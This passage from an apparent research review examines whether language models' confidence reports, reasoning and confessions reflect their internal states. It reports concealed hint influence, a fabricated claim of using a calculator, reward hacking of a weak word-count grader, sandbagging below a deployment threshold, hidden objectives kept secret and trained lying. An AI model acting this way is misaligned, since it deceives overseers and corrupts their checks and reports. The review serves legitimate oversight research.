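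Kumaran probed Gemma 4 at the same position, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. The probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. All three measures of confidence combined predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations predicted the choice better than the reports and token probabilities did. Most of this signal appeared only after the answer, as the AUROC for the choice was 0.68 at the end of the question.

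The two probes also read nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.01), so moving the activations along one would hardly change the reading on the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation between the direction that predicts a model's accuracy and the one that predicts its stated confidence. So a model can contain a usable estimate of its accuracy that its reports mostly don't reflect.

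To test whether the signal behind the ratings affects Gemma 4's choice to commit or abstain, Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token confidence. The two overlapped, with a cosine between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed the overlap and added the part specific to stated confidence at the point where the model makes the choice. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of answers without steering. The direction specific to token confidence also changed the choice.

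This is the most direct evidence that a signal behind the report also influences the action, but it comes from one model and 200 test questions per condition. Kumaran didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

Kumaran interprets the result as evidence that the report and the action reflect a shared internal state. The experiment does not show that the report causes the action, and in this design the report couldn't, because the model never sees its rating when it makes the choice. If the report and the action only share an internal state, the report can stop reflecting that state without any change in the action.

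### Where confidence training acts

Guo and colleagues, who concluded that confidence training mostly sharpens an existing signal, also looked at where in the model the training acts. They compared the original and trained models at the point where each writes its confidence, and decoded the number each layer's activations favored. In the original model, the late layers settled on a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. In the trained model, they moved toward a low number for many wrong answers. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

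Training changed the model's predictions mostly at the confidence digits and much less in the reasoning. The researchers infer that this training acts on a late stage that puts the existing signal into words. For comparison, they trained another version to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure, and that training changed late-layer activations much more.

Research on untrained overconfidence makes a late translation stage more plausible. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, which raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most influential components made stated confidence much better calibrated. If adjusting a few components near the output can correct stated confidence, training may be able to do so without changing anything the model's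 choices depend on.

These measurements could have missed a larger effect, however. Guo and colleagues assessed how much each layer had changed with centered kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same set of cases. Because the calculation first subtracts each network's average activation, adding one constant vector to every case in a layer wouldn't change that layer's score. Yet adding such a vector lowered Gemma 3's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7%, so a model could look almost unchanged on this measure and still behave very differently. The reward also applied to the whole response, so training could change more than the confidence digits. The comparison is observational. The researchers used confidence to trigger a search for more evidence and didn't test whether the model itself became more willing to abstain.

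### When one report shapes the next

When an agent states its confidence more than once, a later report can draw on an earlier one. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for documents before answering a question, and that state their confidence after each search and again after the final answer. In four models without calibration training, the confidence stated after the last search was better calibrated than the confidence stated after the answer, even though both were based on the same documents.

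The researchers used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another. In runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that ended in a wrong answer, they inserted the average activations from runs that ended in a right answer. Doing this at the earlier confidence number raised the expected digit of the final confidence by up to 0.36, compared with at most 0.07 at the last token of the answer. The final report thus depended more on the earlier number than on the end of the answer it was supposed to assess. But even the larger increase was modest, at about a third of a digit, so the final number isn't simply a copy of the earlier one.

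Xu and colleagues then trained both numbers together, which improved calibration and kept accuracy about the same. This kind of training might affect actions in a way that isn't possible in Kumaran's two-stage design, because the earlier number is in the text the agent reads when it chooses whether to search again or answer. If training lowers that number, the agent may search more, even if its internal estimate hasn't changed. Barkan and colleagues' models, which wrote a number before deciding on a contract, mostly acted in line with it. A tester could check for this effect by editing the number in the agent's text and counting how often the agent searches again.

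### Loosening the tie or moving the shared state

Confidence rewards push a model's report toward accuracy, while the untrained report mainly follows the model's readiness to act. Training might change only how the model puts its internal signals into words. The report might start to use the direction that predicts correctness instead of the one that predicts commitment. It would then become more accurate, but the model would commit to the same answers as before, so the report would be a worse guide to what the model does. Guo and colleagues' late-stage account makes this kind of drift a real possibility.

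Training could instead change the state that the model stores after its answer. Kumaran's steering result suggests that this would also change the model's choices, since moving the activations along the direction behind stated confidence was enough to alter abstention. The reward would then improve the belief that drives the model's actions along with the report. Both kinds of change could also happen at once, in proportions that depend on the training method.

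The table lists measurements that could separate the two, assuming that training lowers an overconfident model's stated confidence and that the tester uses the same answers before and after training.

| Measurement | If only the translation changes | If the shared state changes |
|---|---|---|
| How well stated confidence predicts correctness | Improves | Improves |
| How often the model abstains when nobody asks for its confidence | Stays the same | Rises |
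| How well stated confidence predicts abstention | Probably falls | Stays high |
| Reading of the original abstention probe after the answer | Stays the same | Moves toward abstaining |

Calibration studies usually report only the first row. The measure in the third row can miss drift that lowers every number but keeps them in the same order. The abstention rate would still reveal that drift.

For the last row, the tester should apply the probe from the original model to the trained one. A newly fitted probe could hide the change by finding the same information in a different place. The old probe can also fail only because training has rearranged the activations, so a useful check is patching, which means inserting the trained model's activations from after the answer into the original model. If the original then abstains more often, training has changed something that the original model's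 choices depend on.

The experiment also needs a copy trained for the same time on correctness alone, because reinforcement learning might change how often a model abstains even without a confidence reward.

Some studies have made parts of this comparison. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a model to report what a probe reads. In Qwen3-14B, a probe for correctness, placed between the reasoning and the answer, had a calibration error of 0.015 on trivia questions, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. The researchers replaced the stated confidence in the model's own responses with the probe's reading, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On unfamiliar question sets, calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.11. Training on responses with the original numbers left it at 0.52, with nearly the same accuracy.

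The new reports also tracked the probe on individual responses. In the quarter of responses where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's reading, the new reports differed from that reading by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for a version trained on the original numbers. So training can connect a report to a chosen internal signal with little effect on the answers. But this signal was chosen because it predicts correctness. If Qwen's readiness to commit lies in a separate direction, as Gemma 4's does, the method could produce the drift that the late-stage account predicts. Xi and colleagues took the probe readings from the original model and judged the new reports against outcomes, so their results don't show whether the trained model's internal state or choices also changed.

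In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method of Ma and colleagues, which rewards answers and confidence separately, on Qwen3-8B and then probed the trained model. On competition mathematics, a probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.89 in the untrained model and 0.93 in the trained one, so the information about correctness apparently survived training. However, they fitted a new probe to each model, so the two could be reading different directions, and they caution that similar scores don't show that the activations stayed the same. The probes also predict whether an answer is right, so they don't measure the model's choices.

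Experiments by Sarfati and colleagues on a forecasting model show that a report can still track an internal signal after reinforcement learning. They removed news articles from the model's prompt or added a misleading one, then compared the change in its stated probability with the change in a correctness probe. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, including many in which the written reasoning showed no sign that the evidence had mattered. The change in stated probability is a change in the report, although the researchers call it behavioral. Having the model bet on each event before and after the evidence changed would show whether its actions changed too.

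## Studies of unfaithful self-reports

Language models misdescribe themselves even when nobody has trained them to. Researchers have found errors in the reasons models give for their answers, in their explanations of how they worked something out, and in how sure or doubtful their wording sounds. A self-report is faithful if it matches what went on inside the model, whether or not the model's answer is right.

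### The reasons for an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this text gives the real reasons for their answers. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always came first. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the first option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. When the first option was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail.

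This design works because the experimenter controls one of the causes. If a model changes its answer when the cue is added, the cue probably made the difference, and a complete explanation would mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used the same idea in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

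Further reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the disclosure rate only modestly before it leveled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time. This is close to drift, because training changed what drove the answers without a matching change in the reasons the models gave. However, these reports were explanations rather than confidence reports, and the training did not reward the models for making them accurate.

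Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or more varied open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3.5-27B. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on it. Disclosure varied with the hint and with the model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had no clear relation to model size.

| What the hint said | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Share whose reasoning credited the hint |
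|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A model may also switch answers by chance, and then it has no influence to disclose. The sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target option to first place, was followed by 186 switches. Even if all 186 happened by chance, and chance caused as many in the first row, that would explain fewer than half of the 419 switches in that row that the model didn't credit to the hint in its reasoning.

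The rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Under a more lenient method, which looked for keywords first, models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time. They evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time but presented the professor's view as a reason only about half the time. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of disclosure explain the difference. A single disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

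Young also used keywords to compare the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

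Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on ordinary questions, a model may answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as when it gave the same answer twice. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer.

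Omitting a cause from an explanation is less serious than naming a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and any short explanation leaves out most such influences. But omissions matter to an overseer who wants to predict behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning contains no false claims about what caused the model's action, but a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it.

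### The method of calculation

Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer when no one has tried to influence them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced which internal components contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while a parallel path worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

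Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. Nothing in training required the description to match the method. The description is a good account of how people add, so a reader who checked only whether the arithmetic made sense would find no fault with it.

The same researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Without the suggestion, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. These are case studies of one small model, and Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.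 The researchers could therefore have missed a calculation. The evidence is stronger in the addition case, where they found a working method that differs from the one the model described.

### How sure the wording sounds

Confidence can be expressed in words as well as numbers, for example by "I think" or "definitely". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared this wording with how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. They defined the decisiveness of a claim $A$ as the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, and had another model estimate this. They then sampled 20 more answers and took the share that didn't contradict the claim as the model's confidence. The score for the claim is

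$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness}(A) - \text{confidence}(A)|.$$

Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give a different year. Its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so it scores 0.6. The researchers averaged the scores evenly across levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 overall.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and three smaller models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they expressed no doubt. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. Most scores barely changed because the models often hedged claims they repeated consistently and firmly stated inconsistent ones.

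Models might use words like "perhaps" consistently but in a different sense from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its answers agreed 90% of the time, a reader could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each expression, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets, so the confidence that an expression indicates changes with the subject.

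Most models ranked the expressions in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, so a reader could learn little from this model's choice of hedge beyond the fact that it had hedged.

Written reasoning hasn't solved the problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the decisiveness of each step in a chain of thought and compared it with three measures of confidence. One used token probabilities, another combined these with the model's internal states, and the third resampled each step to see whether the model would write something consistent. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability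 measure but only 0.10 with the resampling measure, so whether the wording seems faithful depends on which measure is used.

In the same study, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned to imitate long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Such before-and-after comparisons are rare. The table shows average scores on graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from internal states and token probabilities |
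|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The wording became much more hesitant, while the internal measures fell far less or rose. Imitation evidently taught the models to express doubt as a matter of style. One would expect this pattern if training can change a report without changing the confidence behind it, although the study didn't test whether the models acted differently. The size of the gap also calls for caution because it depends on the divisor the researchers chose for the measure in the third column, which isn't a probability. They averaged the negative log probabilities of the most likely tokens, divided by 8 and capped the result at 1.

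Gani and colleagues tried prompts from *MetaFaith* (2025), including one telling a model that it has good access to its own confidence. These prompts had made other models' wording more faithful. In reasoning models, they improved accuracy but left faithfulness about the same. Fine-tuning is more promising. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues added hedges to a model's own answers according to how much those answers varied, then trained the model on the result. It learned to hedge more faithfully without changing how often it gave each answer.

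In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose this kind of faithfulness as a goal for developers. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that this is achievable in principle because it requires information only about the model's own state, not about the truth. But the goal can conflict with calibration, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still report confidence.

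The variability of a model's answers across samples is also an imperfect measure of the belief that drives its actions. Developers can make the answers more varied by raising the sampling temperature, without changing the model's weights. So if the confidence a model expresses in words doesn't match the variability of its answers, the words misrepresent one aspect of its behavior, but the model might still bet or abstain in line with them.

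### Reports that follow an internal state

Some experiments have found self-reports that depend on what is happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used activation steering to insert a concept such as "bread" into a model. Lindsey told the model that a thought might be injected, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

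Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary released models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push toward agreement. Models that had only learned to predict text did no better than chance.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 study of open models, found that the text-prediction version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training the model only to imitate the better responses didn't produce this ability.

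The study also found that training can suppress a report. The fully trained Gemma detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. After the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied injections even though its middle layers contained clear signs of them. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

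These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" from the ordinary Gemma is almost certainly right, but a "no" still leaves a 47% chance that there was one, which gives an overseer little reassurance.

The ability may also be narrower than it looks. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models detect an intervention much more reliably than they identify it, and that they can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. The models may only notice that something is odd. Reporting confidence requires more, because the model has to read how strong an internal signal is even when nothing unusual has happened.

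A closer test is whether a model has information about itself that another model could not learn from its behavior. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and the results suggest that it used information an outside observer lacked. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This result bears more directly on confidence because the study compared what models said with the probabilities they assigned.

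### From reasons to probabilities

People's writing is full of explanations and expressions of doubt, so a model can learn to produce both without drawing on its internal state. Lindsey warns that models can learn from training data how to sound introspective. A confidence report's fluency is therefore no evidence that it is faithful. Developers can, however, check a confidence number against outcomes and train the model accordingly. They usually can't train a model's explanations of addition this way, because they have no record of how it actually adds.

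An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a faithful probability. Suppose a professor's opinion raises a model's acting belief in an answer from 40% to 90%. The model states 90%, bets accordingly and explains its answer without mentioning the professor. The explanation is unfaithful, but the stated confidence accurately reports the belief the model acts on. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied showed part of this pattern, since its stated probability often responded to evidence that its written reasoning ignored. The reverse can also happen if a model lists every real influence on its answer and then states 95% by default, whatever its acting belief.

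Calibration does not test any of Lindsey's criteria for introspection, which help specify what a faithful confidence report would need. The description must be accurate about the internal state, it must change when that state changes, and the state must influence it without going through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it.

The hint experiments could be adapted to test confidence directly. Young asked models only for an answer, but a tester could also ask for a confidence number and, in a separate conversation with the same hint, offer a bet on that answer. If the hint changed the bets but not the number, the model would be acting on a belief that its stated confidence did not reflect.

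## Experiments with a separate channel for honest reports

Some developers have tried to train honest self-reports by giving the report its own place in the output and its own reward. The closest trial on a leading model is confession training, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2025. Confessions are about misconduct, not probabilities, but they raise the same question as a separately rewarded confidence number because one reward shapes the model's actions and another shapes its account of them.

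### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. The model first answers the user. A system message then prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a programming task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

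The separation removes the direct incentive to hedge, much as freezing an answer before rewarding the confidence report does. Training doesn't reinforce a kind of misconduct just because it is easy to confess. However, the grader doesn't see the model's chain of thought, so the reward depends on whether the confession fits the visible answer, whatever information the model used to write the confession.

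OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts. Averaged across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to count all runs, including those without violations. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, it failed to confess 22%. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they don't depend on written reasoning that the model can copy.

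GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, which improved its confessions only modestly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions from before and after a newer training run. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

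Training seemed to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. They matter more for the question of drift, because the confession described the output correctly but left out the reason for it.

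A second result supports the same conclusion. Barak and colleagues had an automated monitor judge, among other things, whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model's answer, using either the model's confession or its chain of thought. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. They find this unsurprising, since the model is asked to confess which rules it broke, not what influenced its answer.

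### Why a weak grader can be enough

OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool. A weaker model graded both the answers and the confessions on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted words badly, and the model being trained learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer faulty answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the trained model admitted nearly every violation.

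Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing two probabilities. Let $h$ be the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. Confessing earns more on average whenever

$$h > d.$$

Even if dishonest confessions fool the grader half the time, a model does better by confessing honestly as long as honest confessions succeed more often than that. They usually should, because they are easier to verify. For example, a model that faked a word count in a letter can point to the sentence where it did so, and the grader then has to check only that claim instead of searching the whole letter for faults.

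The inequality can also go the other way. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement so subtly that the grader would notice in only 1 case in 200, while the honest explanation is complicated enough that the grader wrongly rejects it 1 time in 10. A confession that omits the tampering is then accepted 99.5% of the time and an honest one 90%, so training favors listing a few minor faults and omitting the tampering. Barak has said that OpenAI is exploring graders with more computing time than the model, as well as heavy penalties for omissions. In this example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to be more than 19 times the reward for an accepted confession for honesty to earn more on average. Research on eliciting latent knowledge is about this situation. The word-count experiment doesn't test it, since anyone can count the words once told where to look.

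### Learning to admit mistakes

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give some false answers and then admit them, and found that it also admitted to hidden objectives in much harder situations. They gave the model tasks with a hidden objective, such as tutoring a user while steering them to a suspicious link, and told it to keep the objective secret. Afterwards they asked it whether it had hidden goals. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted to with the share of its admissions that were true. The untrained model never admitted anything and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases where it had none.

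The trained model completed its hidden objectives and went undetected by a monitor about as often as before. So fine-tuning can greatly change a model's self-reports without changing the behavior they describe. The developers wanted that result here, because the reports became more accurate.

The result is weaker evidence of access to internal states than it might seem. The hidden objective was written in the model's prompt, so the model only had to repeat text it had been told to conceal. When Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about transcripts that an unmodified GPT-4.1 had produced, detection got only slightly worse. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When user and system instructions conflicted, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Confessing also required disobeying a system instruction.

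Li and colleagues learned more by varying the training data. When they trained the model only to give the false answers, the accuracy of its later admissions fell from 99% to 72%. Some of the answers' dishonesty had spread to the admissions, which had not been trained. Training a model to admit mistakes it didn't make apparently teaches it little about admitting its own. When they trained only the admissions and supplied the false answers as context, the model revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task.

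A further experiment used questions on which the truth differed from the model's apparent belief. These were very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. In one version of the training data, the model called the correct answer true and its own answer false. In the other, it did the reverse. Honesty about hidden objectives mostly disappeared when the training data matched the truth, and largely came back when the data matched the model's apparent belief.

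This raises a concern about confidence training, which nearly always uses outcomes as labels. On a question that a model confidently gets wrong every time, a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating 0%, which resembles the version of the data that didn't make honesty generalize. On most training questions, truth and belief agree. But an overconfident model gets many questions confidently wrong, and training changes its stated confidence most on those. It could learn from them to report something other than its belief in the confidence slot. The comparison is loose, since Li and colleagues trained yes-or-no admissions by imitation and didn't measure confidence or bets.

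### An honest-only block that repeated the lies

Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a marked-off part of a model's output could be honest when its ordinary answers are not. They started with general honesty training in the normal chat format, which raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings that the training hadn't covered. In three of these settings, the researchers had deliberately trained models to lie, for instance about a particular fact, and honesty training on unrelated material reduced that lying.

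The researchers then added a block, marked by special tags, and trained the model to write only honest statements in it. To help the model treat the block as separate from its ordinary answers, they tried training it to write there in a different style. They also tried training it to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions it answered honestly in the block. None of these methods worked better than general honesty training with the tags added only at test time, and the model told the same lies in the block as in its ordinary answers.

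However, *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed a model's belief along with its answers, a block that repeats the falsehood reports that belief accurately. Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models and verified their hidden beliefs so that testers can tell a lie from an error. In the Anthropic experiments, the gain from unrelated honesty training suggests that at least some of the models still had the truth available, and for those models the honest-only block did fail.

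### The dispute over what confession training improved

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic ran these experiments, has questioned how to interpret OpenAI's. He says self-report training might correct dishonesty, so that a model that would have lied now tells the truth, or it might create a separate output channel that stays honest even when the model's ordinary answers aren't. Marks thinks there is good evidence that it can correct dishonesty, provided that the training covers situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. He doesn't think anyone has clearly shown that it can create a separate honest channel, but he expects this to be possible because models often write things in their chain of thought that they conceal in their answers.

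Marks questioned OpenAI's result because there may have been no dishonesty to correct. The training tasks put no particular pressure on the model to lie in its confessions, and it confessed fairly well from the start. At first he also suggested that the model had only learned what the grader rewards. Gabriel Wu and Boaz Barak, two of the OpenAI authors, replied that training and testing used different judges. The training judge had a general instruction to score a confession's accuracy, while the test judge checked whether the confession admitted one specific kind of misconduct, on tasks unlike those in training. Marks accepted this and withdrew the suggestion.

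Wu also reported that the team had reexamined the untrained model's failed confessions and found no case in which it had left something out on purpose. This answers a question Marks had asked, but it supports his reading as much as the team's. If the model wasn't concealing anything before training, training can't have improved its confessions by removing concealment. Marks's best guess is that the trained model is more thorough. Wu thinks this may be right, though he doesn't rule out that honesty improved too. He adds that the training grader seemed to score longer confessions higher. On some tests, he says, the model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done, as one would expect if it had learned to list more possible faults.

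The word-count experiment is harder to explain away, because there the model did learn to deceive a grader and then admitted it. But OpenAI didn't run the same training without the confession reward, so we don't know how much of the rise in confession accuracy came from that reward. Barak expects that accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Marks expects that accuracy wouldn't have fallen and might have risen, based on unpublished experiments in which a model learned to cheat at programming tasks.

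Marks also suggests requesting the confession through an ordinary follow-up question from the user, with everything else unchanged. If that worked equally well, the special format would have no effect, and the model would just have become more candid in general. He also proposes that OpenAI repeat the study in a setting where the untrained model lies when it confesses. The January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues includes none of these comparisons.

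### An honest persona in separate weights

Something close to the follow-up-question comparison exists for a different method, described in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026). The method puts the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. It is then switched on, and the model reviews its answer in the voice of an "honest persona" and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter is off during answering, training the reporter can't change the answers. The separation is stronger than in OpenAI's method, where the same weights produce both outputs.

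They tested it on a Llama-3.3-70B model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these made-up biases was a preference for irrelevant population figures.

| Reviewer | Cheating responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The cheating model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, without the adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% |
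| The cheating model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Dietz and colleagues interpret the difference between the last two rows as a sign that the persona draws on knowledge that only the cheating model has. But those rows differ in training as well as in access, because the adapter, unlike the ordinary Llama, had learned from thousands of examples how to review answers.

*Ablating Split Personality Training*, by a member of the team, tested whether the detector relied on the model's private knowledge or only on the text. The same training on an ordinary Llama, which had never learned to cheat, produced an equally good detector, so the adapter had evidently learned to recognize this kind of cheating from the text. Some private knowledge also came through, though the detector didn't need it to score well. The cheating model's reviews used the word "reward" 10.8% of the time, against 0.5%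 for the ordinary model's, and one of them cited an "Oxford study" from the invented story about the biases.

The special persona was also unnecessary. An ordinary follow-up question worked at least as well, and a model trained with the follow-up question reached its best accuracy on held-out examples, 95.2%, in less than half the training time the persona version took to reach 92.9%. This agrees with Anthropic's result for the honest-only block. However, the cheating in this benchmark is fairly visible, and a marked channel might help more where cheating is harder to see.

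Another result in the original paper fits the same account. In one variant, Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on only after the answer, so that it read the activations the model had produced while writing the answer. This variant had the most direct access to the original activations, but its overall accuracy was 85% to 87%, compared with 96% when the adapter was active from the beginning and altered them. The researchers trained each variant only once, so the difference may not be reliable.

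Barak and colleagues hope for the opposite in confessions, because the confessing model shares its weights with the model that answered and can attend to the activations behind the answer, including unwritten reasoning. They haven't measured how much this helps. They suggest checking whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. The same check would suit confidence reports, since Xiao and colleagues found that these can be accurate without inside knowledge.

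Gains from this kind of training may also be narrow. In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic reported that fine-tuned lie detectors, when used outside the settings they were trained on, barely beat prompted detectors, and that larger prompted models often did better.

### Confessions without a fault behind them

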